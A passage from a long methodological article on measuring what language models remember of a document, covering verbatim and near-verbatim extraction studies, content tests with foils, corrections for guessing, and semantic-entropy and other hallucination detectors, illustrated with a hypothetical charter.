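| Pythia 12B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the 200 books were more like *Sandman Slim*. At the other extreme, Llama 3.1 70B could start from the first few words of *Harry Potter* and generate a nearly exact copy of the whole book.

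Size does not explain all of these differences. At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while the similarly large Qwen 2.5 72B and DeepSeek V1 67B had memorised about 6% and 4%. Newer Llama models also tended to have memorised more of a given book than older ones of similar size. Training choices therefore matter a great deal, although the experiments do not show which ones.

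Recall also varied within books. The seven largest models reproduced the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which contain famous lines that many websites quote. Phi 4, which Microsoft did not train on whole copyrighted books, reproduced a few passages of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but these were quotations from other sources, including the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. Likewise, a match on the famous sentence from the charter's preamble would not show that the model was trained on the charter itself.

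The researchers chose half of the books at random and the rest for reasons such as fame, obscurity or a role in a lawsuit. The results show how widely recall can vary, but they are not an estimate of recall for books in general.

### Counting small changes

Exact matching treats a misplaced space as a complete failure. In their near-verbatim study, Cooper and colleagues accept any continuation within five edits of the 50-token original. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token.

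The number of acceptable variants is enormous. For a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to replace just two of the 50. Nobody can calculate the probability of each one, but almost all of them are so unlikely that they hardly matter. The researchers therefore look for the likely ones with a modified beam search, a method that follows several promising continuations at once:

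1. The search begins with the prefix and considers the model's 40 most probable next tokens.
2. It keeps the 20 most probable beginnings, extends each of them with its own 40 most probable next tokens, and again keeps the best 20.
3. It repeats this until the continuations are 50 tokens long. After the last token it keeps all of them, up to 800.
4. It discards those more than five edits from the original and adds up the probabilities of the rest.

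The total is a minimum because the search may have dropped some acceptable variants. The search takes about as much compute as 20 ordinary attempts, whereas a reliable estimate by sampling can take around 100,000 attempts. For the *Gatsby* passage with an exact probability of 14.3%, the search found a total of 71.6%.

If near-verbatim matches are counted, Llama 2 70B could reproduce 4,324 of the overlapping passages in *The Great Gatsby*, each with a probability of at least 0.1%. Exact matching would have missed 1,606 of them. For 1,289 of those, the exact text had a probability of zero, because at least one of its tokens was never among the 40 that the model could choose from. In one of the missed passages, the model had a 78% chance of writing a version that differed only in the spacing around a dash.

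In *Gatsby*, the exact wording typically made up a smaller share of the total probability in larger models, perhaps because they had learned from several editions. On Wikipedia articles, its share rose slightly with model size but remained very low. The next table shows how much the results for OLMo 2 32B depend on the test.

| Share of Wikipedia passages extracted | Exact match | Up to five edits |
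|---|---|---|
| Most probable continuation only | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Any passage with a probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The most lenient test finds about four times as many passages as the strictest. The rates for articles written after the training cutoff stayed near zero, so chance matches are unlikely to explain the increase.

The edits the researchers saw in *Gatsby* included changes to spelling, punctuation and syntax, which rarely alter the meaning. But in the charter, replacing "21 days" with "30 days" could also be a single edit. A near-verbatim test can therefore count a clause as recalled even though the model confabulated the one detail that matters. For documents like this, the tester needs to check which tokens changed as well as how many.

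### Long passages from commercial assistants

Testers can seldom see the probabilities these calculations use in commercial assistants, so they have to work from the output. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four assistants in August and September 2025. They gave each one the opening of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue, without supplying any more of the text.

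Over thousands of words, even a good copy contains small differences, but very short matches prove little. The researchers' matching rule deals with both problems:

1. A program finds runs of words that are identical in the book and the output and come in the same order.
2. It joins neighbouring runs if the gap between them is no more than two words, then drops any that are still shorter than 20 words.
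3. It joins the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words, then drops any with fewer than 100 matching words.
4. It counts the matching words, leaving out the gaps, and divides the total by the length of the book.

The gaps must also be of similar length in both texts, so the program does not join unrelated passages. The rule is strict and misses some real recall, such as passages the model reproduces in the wrong order.

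| Results from Ahmed and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of *Harry Potter* recovered | 95.8% | 76.8% | 70.3% | 4.0% |
| Longest passage in *Harry Potter* (words) | 6,658 | 9,070 | 6,337 | 821 |
| Longest passage in *Frankenstein* | 8,732 | 448 | 275 | 474 |
| Longest passage in *The Hobbit* | 8,835 | 571 | 1,816 | 205 |
| Longest passage in *A Game of Thrones* | 1,091 | 138 | 836 | 0 |

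Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most combinations of book and assistant gave 10% or less, but the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 reproduced still comes to about 3,700 words. The control was a novel from July 2025, after all four training cutoffs, and none of the assistants could continue even its opening.

These figures do not show which assistants remember more, because each comes from a single run and the settings differed between assistants. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused the plain request, so their results do not show what an ordinary user would have received. The researchers mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorised. Newer models have since replaced all four assistants.

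### What a failed test leaves open

GPT-4.1 scored low on *Harry Potter* because it refused to continue after the first chapter. The test ended there, so it doesn't show whether the model had memorised the later chapters.

A short prefix can also understate how much a model recalls. Cooper and colleagues extracted about 12.5% of *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. A tester who supplies only the charter's title and a few words of a clause may therefore record a failure, even though the model would have produced the rest if given a full page of the preceding text.

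Other passages leave a measurable trace in the weights but can almost never be extracted. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a later Dan Brown novel that Llama 3.1 70B could not have seen. They counted a passage as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than any passage of the later novel, excluding quotations from older sources, and found that the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But only 12.3% of the book was in passages that the model had at least a 95% chance of reproducing exactly within 100,000 attempts.

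The thresholds in this study ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, depending on the book. A model making a thousand attempts a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe to reproduce even a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹. A passage may therefore count as memorised even though the model cannot recall it in any useful sense.

Fine-tuning can extract text that ordinary prompting does not, as both Liu and colleagues and their critic Cooper accept. A failed test therefore does not prove that the text is absent from the weights.

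### Earlier tests

Before these methods, researchers tried several less direct ways of detecting familiar wording. *Speak, Memory* (2023), by Kent Chang and others, introduced name cloze. The tester hides a character's name in a passage from a novel and asks the model to fill it in. The passage contains no other names, so a correct answer suggests that the model's training data included text from the book.

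The weakness of name cloze is its short answer. Cooper and colleagues list *Speak, Memory* among papers that rely on short matches without comparing them with text the model cannot have seen. A model might also work out a name from a plot summary. Name cloze is therefore better evidence that a model is familiar with a book than that it has memorised a particular sentence.

In 2024, Duarte and others proposed DE-COP, a multiple-choice test in which the model has to pick the original passage over three paraphrases. The test requires neither probabilities nor long outputs, and it may detect wording that a model can recognise but not reproduce. Guessing gives 25%, but a higher score alone doesn't show that the model recognises the wording, because the original may sound more natural than the paraphrases, especially if a machine wrote them. A fair test also needs results on similar documents that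 appeared after the model's training.

Membership inference instead tests whether a given text was in the training data at all. The usual evidence is that the model assigns the text an unexpectedly high probability. In 2024, Duan and others found that such methods did barely better than guessing on large language models in most settings. Some apparent successes came from comparing older training texts with newer ones from outside the training data, so the method may have detected the difference in age.

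The Wikipedia comparison by Cooper and colleagues could have a similar weakness, because its training passages date from 2021 to 2023 and its controls from 2024. The researchers acknowledge that their guarantee against false positives depends on how well the two groups match. Their work still makes positive findings of membership more reliable. If a model assigns a long passage a far higher probability than comparable unseen text, the passage or a near copy was almost certainly in the training data. A passage that falls short of the threshold may still have been in the training data.

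Even a correct answer about membership says little about recall. The charter could have been in the training data and left almost nothing behind.

### Wording without content, and content without wording

GPT-4.1 scored zero on *A Game of Thrones*, but its continuation was clearly about the same story. In it, Ser Waymar faced the Others in the cold, sword raised, while Will watched. The novel describes a shadow with flesh "pale as milk", and one of GPT-4.1's passages describes a shadow with armour "pale as bone". Ahmed and colleagues found that all four assistants often produced text like this, with the right characters and plot elements in different words. They did not measure how much of it was accurate, and their matching rule does not count it.

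A model that scores zero on a wording test may still recall the document's gist well, or it may remember only a few names and fluently invent the rest. The score alone cannot distinguish between these cases.

A high score shows that a model can produce a clause's wording after a given opening, but not that it can use the clause to answer a question. A model may complete "Every meeting requires notice of" with "21 days" and still give the wrong number when someone asks how far in advance the public must hear about a meeting. Jang and colleagues found this kind of gap with their fictional capitals, which one model could supply in a familiar sentence but not in a list.

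## Testing whether a model knows the content

A test of content has to ask about the charter, and a question can give away part of its own answer. "How much notice must the Review Panel give before a meeting?" reveals that the charter has a Review Panel, that the panel meets and that it must give notice. The steps that reveal least should therefore come first:

1. The tester gives the title and the name of the public body, and asks for everything the model can say about the charter.
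2. The tester asks for the chapter headings in order.
3. The tester asks specific questions without suggesting answers, such as how many days' notice a meeting needs.
4. The tester offers pairs of statements, one true and one a foil (a plausible false statement written to match it), and the model picks the true one.
5. The tester asks about chapters and clauses that do not exist.

Before starting, the tester lists the 40 points from the text and marks those that newspapers or the law blog also reported. The tester keeps search tools off, asks each question in a new conversation, and never tells the model whether an answer was right.

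A tester's feedback matters because small hints add up. In *Priced Guidance*, Wen, Ma and Liang (2026) had models work out the central ideas of 87 recent research papers by asking multiple-choice questions, which another model answered using a summary of the paper. If the first model had given an answer probability p, learning that it was correct counted as −log₂ p bits of help, so settling a choice between two equally likely options counted as 1 bit. For half of the papers, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 reached the central idea with about 70 bits of help or less. A tester who confirmed the answers to 70 such two-way choices would give about the same amount of help.

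### Free recall and headings

Asking the model whether it knows the charter is a poor way to begin. *PaperScorer* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.5 remembered the decisions on papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Given only a paper's title, the model claimed to remember the decision for 30% of papers from 2025 and 7% from 2026, but the decisions it gave were right only about half to three quarters of the time.

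When asked to continue the abstracts, the model reproduced almost none of the real text. The average overlap was at most 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, lower than two unrelated abstracts would normally score from common words alone. The model probably wrote very little, so this result may reflect refusals as well as missing knowledge.

An open request for content produces statements that the tester can check. These statements tend to understate what the model knows, because the request gives it less help than any later step. A three-paragraph summary, for example, will leave out details that the model could supply if asked.

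It can also overstate knowledge, because much of a charter is predictable. A model with no knowledge of this one could safely write that it has a preamble, sets rules for meetings and provides for appeals, and a lenient grader would give credit for all of this. Wen and colleagues' stricter grader, for example, accepted a model's version of a paper called SkillNet that left out the fact that the skills came from GitHub repositories. That was reasonable in their study, which was about reaching the central idea, but the same standard would count "an independent appeals process" as knowledge of the appeals chapter.

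The tester should therefore compare each statement with the list of 40 points. Calderon and colleagues sorted answers into four groups: correct, incorrect, partly correct (right but more or less specific than the reference answer), and other, which included refusals. They left the last two groups out of their accuracy scores, which made little difference because those groups made up under 5% of answers. A test of partial recall should count answers such as "a few weeks" and "I don't know", because they are important results.

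A model can also know what a document says without being able to name it. *EconCausal* (2025) gave 19 models short descriptions of economic findings and asked for the source paper. Closed-source models gave a correct title, author and journal for 22.7% of the 68 items on average, and open-source models for 0.6%. Naming the paper correctly was not consistently linked to predicting its finding correctly.

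Asking the model for the charter's headings tests whether it knows the structure. This request has to come before the specific questions, since a question about appeals reveals that the charter covers them. "General provisions" and "Appeals" are easy to guess, so correctly naming an unusual heading or listing all the chapters in order is better evidence.

### Specific questions

Specific questions bring out details that a summary omits. Some have answers that are easy to guess, since notice periods are often 7, 14, 21 or 30 days. Leading questions, such as "Meetings need 21 days' notice, don't they?", test the model's willingness to agree more than its recall. Some questions should also be asked in both directions, in separate conversations, because a model that recalls a fact in one direction may not recall it in the other (the reversal curse).

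The tester also has to decide whether the model may reason before it answers. With reasoning, the strongest models in Calderon and colleagues' study failed to recall 11–12% of the Wikipedia facts, less than half as many as without it. Most of this improvement seems to come from better retrieval. Reasoning let models built for it answer direct questions about 40–65% of the facts that they could otherwise supply only in the original context. It also let them answer correctly about 5–20% of the facts that they could not supply even in context, but some of those answers were probably inferences or good guesses. The tester should therefore keep results with and without reasoning separate.

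### Pairs and foils

Pairs of statements test whether the model recognises a point that it may be unable to produce. They work better than asking whether a single statement is true, because some models tend to agree. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that smaller versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 lost more of their ability to reject false statements than of their ability to accept true ones. A model that agrees with everything would accept both "21 days" and "30 days" if asked about them separately, but a pair requires it to choose one.

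The choice of foils determines what the pairs measure. *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (2023) first tested models with unrelated sentences as foils, then with paraphrases of the sentences the models had studied. A model could reject an unrelated sentence by remembering only the gist, but it needed some memory of the wording to reject a paraphrase. A test of content needs foils that keep the style of the true statement but change one fact.

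*CLIPPER* (2025) creates such foils by asking a model to write a specific, self-contained statement about events in a book, then to change it as little as possible so that it sounds plausible but is wrong. For the charter, the tester should word both statements differently from the original text, so that a model can't choose the true one just by remembering a sentence.

Even among careful foils, the choice can affect the result. In *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026), the smallest OLMo-2 model scored an AUROC of 0.83 at distinguishing 12 famous sentences from versions with one word changed. The score rose to 0.94 when the foils were newly written sentences of similar length, though with only 12 sentences the difference could be chance. *DE-COP* (2024) reports a similar effect from changing who writes the foils. Claude 2.1 scored 0.948 when Claude 2.0 had paraphrased the passages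 and 0.884 when ChatGPT had, so testers should avoid using a model closely related to the tested one to write the foils.

Foils close to the truth are harder to reject. Davidson and colleagues asked models whether a song had held a given place in the American charts in a particular week. The models were more likely to reject a random song from the top ten than one that had held that place a week earlier or later. In the charter, "30 days" would probably be a harder foil for the notice period than "45 days", because 30 days is the deadline for appeals. A model that rejects 45 but chooses 30 over 21 may have confused the notice period with the appeal deadline.

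Asking a model to choose between two statements can't show whether it accepts both. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on changed versions of facts they had already learned, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. So if the charter once required 14 days' notice, "14 days" is an unfair foil for the current text.

### Questions about invented sections

A tester can apply the idea behind tests of invented names to a single document by asking about chapters that do not exist. *Hallucination Mitigation using Agentic AI Natural Language-Based Frameworks* (2025) suggests asking for Carl Sagan's conclusions about consciousness on Mars in the 15th chapter of *Pale Blue Dot*. This example shows how easily such a question can go wrong, because the book has 22 chapters and only the supposed subject of the 15th is made up. A model that described the real chapter would be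 giving a good answer.

The rules in *NeoQA* (2025) for writing questions with false premises help to avoid this. Each question must contain one false premise that contradicts the source and is easy to miss, and the source must not contain a valid answer. A question about the charter's chapter on "complaints" would break the last rule if the charter dealt with complaints under "appeals".

*The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)* (2025) used experts, agreements and technical terms invented by GPT-5.1. The researchers checked by hand and in Google Scholar that none of them existed, but did not measure how hard each one was to spot. A model may therefore do well only because the inventions were easy to spot, and the same caution applies to tests that use invented chapters.

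The tester should mix invented chapters with real ones. If a model declines to describe eight of ten invented chapters and also eight of ten real ones, it can't tell them apart, and its refusals on the invented ones don't show good judgement. Jung and Gonen's results on invented names suggest asking in two ways, since a model may deny that a chapter exists when asked directly but describe it when the question assumes that it does.

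### How far guessing gets

A control model that cannot have seen the charter takes the same test, given the same title and author. Whatever it gets right comes from general knowledge, the title or clues in the questions. If it also writes that the charter has a preamble and a right of appeal, those two points are not evidence that the tested model knows the document.

The ideal control would be the same model trained without the charter. Kandpal and colleagues made this kind of comparison by training a model twice, but nobody outside the developer can do so for a commercial assistant. Even the phrasing of the training text may affect scores. To isolate that effect, *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) trained one small model on English text and another on the same text after translation into Spanish and back. A control from a different developer will differ from the tested model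 in far more than the phrasing of its training text.

An older version of the tested model is a more practical control, provided its training ended before anyone published the charter. But older models tend to be worse at guessing. Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, measured this by running the DE-COP test, with machine-written paraphrases, on technical books from the publisher O'Reilly Media. They presented the four options in all 24 orders.

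| Who chose | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Blind guessing | 25% |
| People, on the passages in *DE-COP* | 34% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, on books published after its training cutoff | 31% |
| GPT-4o mini, on books published after its training cutoff | 57% |
| GPT-4o, on books published after its training cutoff | 78% |

GPT-4o chose correctly 78% of the time without having seen the books, probably because it could tell human prose from machine prose. Having the same person write the true statements and the foils removes this clue. The table still shows why neither blind guessing nor human readers can replace a control model, and why an older control may make the tested model look better informed than it is.

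When no suitable control model exists, the tester can compare the same model's scores on different documents. Rosenblat and colleagues compared each model's scores on books from before and after its training cutoff. For GPT-4o and the paywalled parts of the books, the AUROC was 0.82, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 0.96. The interval is wide because the analysis included only five books from after the cutoff. The researchers also found that two books they had treated as unseen were contaminated. One of the researchers, Tim O'Reilly, runs the company that published the books.

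Wen and colleagues used publication dates in a similar way when they screened 849 papers for memorisation. They prompted with only the titles, trimmed subtitles that revealed too much, and scored the summaries from 0 to 100. Recall was high for papers published up to November 2025 and fell sharply for later ones. The later scores therefore roughly indicate how well a model can summarise a paper it has not seen from the title alone.

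### Correcting for guessing

The numbers for the charter from here on are invented for illustration. Suppose the tested model chooses the true statement in 31 of 40 pairs, or 77.5%, and the control in 22, or 55%. The standard correction for guessing assumes that the tested model knows a share k of the points and guesses the rest as well as the control does. Its expected score p is then

p = k + (1 − k)c

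where c is the control's score. Solving for k gives

k = (p − c) / (1 − c) = (0.775 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) = 0.5

The model is therefore estimated to know half of the points, or 20. If the pairs are independent, the standard error is

√{[p(1 − p) + (1 − k)² c(1 − c)] / n} / (1 − c)

where n is the number of pairs. With 40 pairs it is about 0.17, so a range of two standard errors on either side runs from about 6 points to about 34. The model's lead of nine pairs over the control is about 2.2 standard errors. This is fairly good evidence that the model knows something about the charter, but a very rough estimate of how much.

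About 120 pairs would reduce the standard error to 0.10. Since the charter has only 40 points, adding foils is easier. If each true statement had three foils and the control scored 30%, the standard error for the same k would be about 0.12.

The estimate also depends on several assumptions:

- The tested model guesses no better than the control. The tester can check this by giving both models the same kind of test on charters that neither has seen. If the tested model scored 65% there and the control 55%, then c should be 0.65, and k would fall to 0.36.
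- The control knows nothing about the charter. If it had seen the law blog, c would be too high and k too low.
- The model either knows a point or has no information about it. In practice, it may reject a foil because it remembers the gist. It may also hold a false belief, such as a notice period of 30 days, and choose the foil every time, whereas a guesser would sometimes be right. With enough false beliefs, k can fall below zero.
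- The points the model knows are no easier to guess than the others. If it knows mostly the predictable ones, the remaining points are harder to guess than c implies, and k is too low.
- The pairs are independent. Several points may come from one newspaper article, so a model that learned one of them probably learned the others. The real uncertainty is then larger than 0.17.

### Recognition without recall

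Suppose the same model answers 14 of the 40 specific questions correctly, gets 18 wrong and replies "I don't know" to eight. If its results on the pairs indicate that it knows 20 points, it recognises about six that it cannot recall.

A model may be able to recognize a correct answer that it cannot produce. Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease, with each fact phrased ten ways. The models learned to judge whether a given answer was right before they could produce it. At some stages they judged answers well above chance but produced almost no correct ones. When training continued on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more gradually and then levelled off.

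GPT-5.4 showed a similar gap with real facts. For basketball games from around 2013, it gave the correct final score 50% of the time, accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. The 84% average for judging scores overstates the gap, because always answering "yes" would score 50%. Correcting for guessing, with c = 0.5, reduces the 84% to 68% and the gap from 34 percentage points to 18. Davidson and colleagues themselves use a different correction, which subtracts the score a model would get by always giving the more common answer and does not rescale the result.

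*Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on a specialised subject lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA's open questions from 65.0% to 44.0%, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests held steady or rose slightly. These tests cover different facts, so the comparison is weaker evidence than Calderon and colleagues' finding, which concerns the same facts in both formats. They found that models could answer reverse questions when given options but often could not without them.

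In the charter test, however, the estimate of six could easily be due to luck. If the model chose correctly in the pairs for all 14 points it had recalled, it got 17 of the other 26 pairs right. Guessing at the control's rate would give about 14 correct answers in those 26 pairs on average, and 17 or more roughly one time in five.

### Reporting the result

A table that compares the two formats point by point shows much more than a single score does. The split of the 17 correct choices in the middle rows is also invented.

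| Answer to the specific question | Points | Right in the pairs | Expected from guessing alone | Estimated number recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 14 | 14 | – | 14 |
| Wrong | 18 | 12 | 9.9 | about 5 |
| "I don't know" | 8 | 5 | 4.4 | about 1 |
| All | 40 | 31 | – | 20 |

In this profile, the model recalled 14 of the 40 points and failed to recall 26. It invented answers for 18 of those 26 (69%, with a standard error of about 9 percentage points) and admitted that it did not know the other eight. The 26 also include about six points that the model recognised but could not recall.

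The tester should list hedged guesses and mistakes the model learned from the law blog separately from invented answers. A few of the 14 right answers may be lucky guesses, and the control's answers to the same questions would help estimate how many.

The eight admissions may also be a poor guide to what the model can tell about its own knowledge. In *How Self-Aware Are LLMs?*, models could answer a question themselves or pass it to a teammate. On multiple-choice science questions, six of nine models were significantly more accurate on the questions they kept than on the full set, typically by about 25 percentage points. On short-answer questions, the same models gained little or nothing unless they had first seen which of their earlier answers were right. The researchers suggest that seeing the correct answer among the options may produce a signal of familiarity, but the multiple-choice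 and short-answer questions also differed in subject.

Finally, the report should show how many of the recalled points were available elsewhere. If newspapers or the law blog had published nine of the 14, only the other five would suggest that the model had learned from the charter itself or a close copy.

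## Telling recalled details from invented ones

People who ask a model for the charter's notice period usually don't have the charter to hand, so they can't check the answer against the text. They can still ask the question again. A model that has retained "21 days" should keep giving that answer, while a model that is inventing the figure may give 14 days on one attempt and 30 on the next.

### Measuring the spread of answers

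SelfCheckGPT, a detector from 2023, works on this principle. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), it samples several outputs from a model and looks for sentences on which they disagree. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues put a number on the disagreement, called semantic entropy:

1. The model answers the same question ten times, with a different random seed each time.
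2. Another model sorts the answers by meaning. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, as "21 days" and "three weeks" do.
3. The researchers add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, scale the totals so that they sum to 1, and calculate

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the total for meaning c.

The answers are sorted by meaning because a model's answers can agree on a fact but differ in wording. Entropy calculated over exact wordings would overstate the model's uncertainty by treating "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" as three different answers. When an assistant's probabilities are unavailable, p(c) can be the fraction of answers in each group, which worked about as well in the researchers' tests.

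Suppose ten answers about the notice period split 5, 3 and 2. Using these fractions, the semantic entropy is

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03

If all ten agree, it is 0. If all ten differ, it is ln 10, or about 2.30.

| Ten answers about the notice period | Semantic entropy | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| "21 days" ten times | 0 | 10 |
| "30 days" ten times | 0 | 0 |
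| "21 days" five times, "30 days" three times, "14 days" twice | 1.03 | 5 |
| "30 days" five times, "21 days" three times, "14 days" twice | 1.03 | 3 |

High entropy suggests that the model's answers to a question are unreliable, but it does not show which answer is right, and the most common one may be wrong.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the measure on 30 combinations of model and question set. Its average AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings, 0.698 for asking the model to judge its own answer, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal states. The classifier did worse when the questions differed from those in its training. The models tested, such as Llama 2 Chat, are now old, but researchers still use the measure, and *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, includes it.

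The sorting can separate compatible answers. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 Chat 70B sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The year does not imply the day, so the method put the two answers in separate groups and the model looked uncertain. A model that alternated between "21 days" and "a few weeks" might look uncertain for the same reason.

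Longer answers need to be split into claims before they are checked, because two summaries of the appeals chapter may differ only in which points they mention. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and extracted 150 factual claims from them. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the researchers averaged the entropy of the answers over the claim's questions. The average separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. Checking a summary of the charter this way would take several extra answers per claim.

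### Inventions that stay the same

An invented detail can pass this test if the model repeats it consistently. Suppose a model has confused the notice period with the appeal deadline and gives "30 days" a probability of 95% on every attempt. There is about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that all ten answers will be "30 days", in which case the semantic entropy will be 0, the same as if the model had recalled the correct figure every time.

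Ten identical answers are also weaker evidence of certainty than they may seem. A model with a 74% chance of giving its most likely answer will still give that answer ten times in a row about 5% of the time.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy is unsuited to detecting errors that a model repeats consistently, such as the same wrong number in ten answers. They don't count these errors as confabulations, but their tests included every wrong answer, so the AUROC probably understates how well the measure finds the arbitrary errors it was designed for.

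Errors that a model repeats across attempts may make up a growing share of its errors as models get larger. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that larger models make far fewer errors that vary between attempts, but repeated errors stay as frequent or become more so. All four types of detector in the study had serious difficulty with the repeated errors. Adding evidence from a second model's internal states helped considerably, because different models often repeat different mistakes.

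Systems that use uncertainty to decide when to search have the same weakness. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes an assistant that searches when the entropy of its answer is high. Wrong answers generally had higher entropy than right ones, but the two groups overlapped. When the model strongly favoured a common misconception, such as a popular misquotation, the answer's entropy was low and the assistant skipped the search that might have corrected it.

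### Changing the wording

Repeating a question in the same words varies only the sampling, while Kim and colleagues' re-elicitation test also varies the wording. They put each question to a model in 30 paraphrases that keep the meaning and add no hints. They combine each paraphrase with three differently worded instructions to give only a short answer and with five sampling settings, which produces 450 answers per question.

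If the model gets the original question wrong, its answers to all the versions of the question determine how the error is classified. If at least one answer is right, the error is a semantic illusion. If none is right but the model admits doubt at least once, the error is expressed uncertainty. If none is right and the model never admits doubt, the error is a confabulation in Kim and colleagues' narrower sense.

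The term "semantic illusion" comes from research on people. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know the ark was Noah's.

About ten paraphrases of a question give nearly the same labels as asking it 450 times. When Kim and colleagues drew smaller sets from the 30 paraphrases, the labels from ten agreed well with those from the full set (κ of about 0.8), and adding more changed little. Models from other families showed a similar pattern. The sampling settings affected the wording of answers more than the labels. Llama 3.1 8B gave word-for-word identical answers only 34% of the time across conditions, but its labels agreed 85% of the time. The researchers therefore recommend using about ten paraphrases with little or no randomness in the sampling.

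If a tester tries more wordings of a question labelled as a confabulation and one gets the right answer, the label changes to semantic illusion, and later wrong answers don't change it back. In the experiment, the rate of such changes levelled off at between 18% and 24%. Because further wordings could still produce right answers, the share of questions labelled as confabulations is an upper limit on the share that no rewording would get the model to answer correctly.

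A lucky guess can also change a label. Suppose a model has no information about the charter and guesses a notice period of 7, 14, 21 or 30 days with equal probability. The correct answer, 21 days, will appear at least once in ten independent attempts 94% of the time, and the test will record a semantic illusion. Kim and colleagues checked that their paraphrases did not make the right answer more likely, but this does not rule out lucky guesses. The problem is probably smaller for their trivia questions, most of which have many possible answers. For a clause with only a few plausible values, the tester should compare how often the right answer appears with the rate for a control model.

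Assigning the labels also requires knowing the right answer, so a reader without the charter cannot assign them. That reader can see only whether the answers change with the wording. Taking a vote among the answers would often fail too. In questions labelled as semantic illusions, the right answer appeared for a median of 17% of the paraphrases with Gemma 3 12B and 13% with Llama 3.1 8B. It would seldom have been the majority answer, though it could still have been the most common if the wrong answers varied enough.

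### Which errors detectors catch

Kim and colleagues used their labels to re-evaluate 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, including SelfCheckGPT. Both models answered questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA without any supporting text, and the methods received only the original questions.

The researchers labelled the questions twice, first using only instructions that asked for an answer, then adding one that told the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. The table gives averages for the seven detectors that rely on a measure of uncertainty.

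| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer-only instructions** | | | |
| Share of wrongly answered questions | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Average hallucination score (0 to 1) | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Errors missed | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| **"I don't know" instruction added** | | | |
| Share of wrongly answered questions | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Average hallucination score (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
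| Errors missed | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |

With both sets of labels, the detectors gave their highest scores to answers that expressed uncertainty and missed them least often. Kim and colleagues count this as a failure, because readers can already see the doubt in those answers. A detector can therefore do well in an evaluation by flagging answers that don't need flagging. Few papers would reveal this problem, since only 35% of the 91 papers Kim and colleagues audited with "hallucination" in the title defined it as a confident error.

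The result is less damaging than it sounds, because a question counts as expressed uncertainty if the model admits doubt in any version of it, even if the model answered the original confidently and wrongly. Most of the questions in this category under the second set of labels had previously counted as confabulations. A detector that flagged them may well have been correctly flagging confident errors.

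The same relabelling explains why the detectors appear to miss more confabulations in the lower half of the table. The detectors and questions were the same, but the errors that were easier to catch were now counted in another column. That left the 4% of questions on which the model never admitted doubt, even when invited to, and the detectors missed half of those. This figure is less certain than the others because so few questions remain, and the methods varied widely (standard deviation 33.5 percentage points).

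The clearest practical lesson is that inviting a model to abstain can reveal doubt that was missing from its original answer. Someone asking about the charter can add that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer. The table cannot show how often a single such request would work, since one admission among many versions was enough to change the label.

Asking for a confidence score seems less useful. When Kim and colleagues asked models to give a percentage with each answer, the models generally gave high scores to their wrong answers too. Most scores near zero came with answers that already said "I don't know".

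Detectors also differ in where they measure uncertainty. Those that use hedges and other signs of doubt in the output were best at detecting expressed uncertainty but worst at detecting confabulations, which contain no such signs. Among the uncertainty-based detectors, those that use a model's internal states detected confabulations best. But the probes that Cheang and colleagues trained performed poorly on wrong answers that draw on real knowledge of the subject.

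Correcting an error is harder than finding one. The uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected but only 2% to 4% of the confabulations. Methods that used outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations. They also did better on semantic illusions, perhaps because the text they supplied did not always contain the missing fact. These results come from two fairly small models answering short factual questions.

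### Certain, wrong and able to answer correctly

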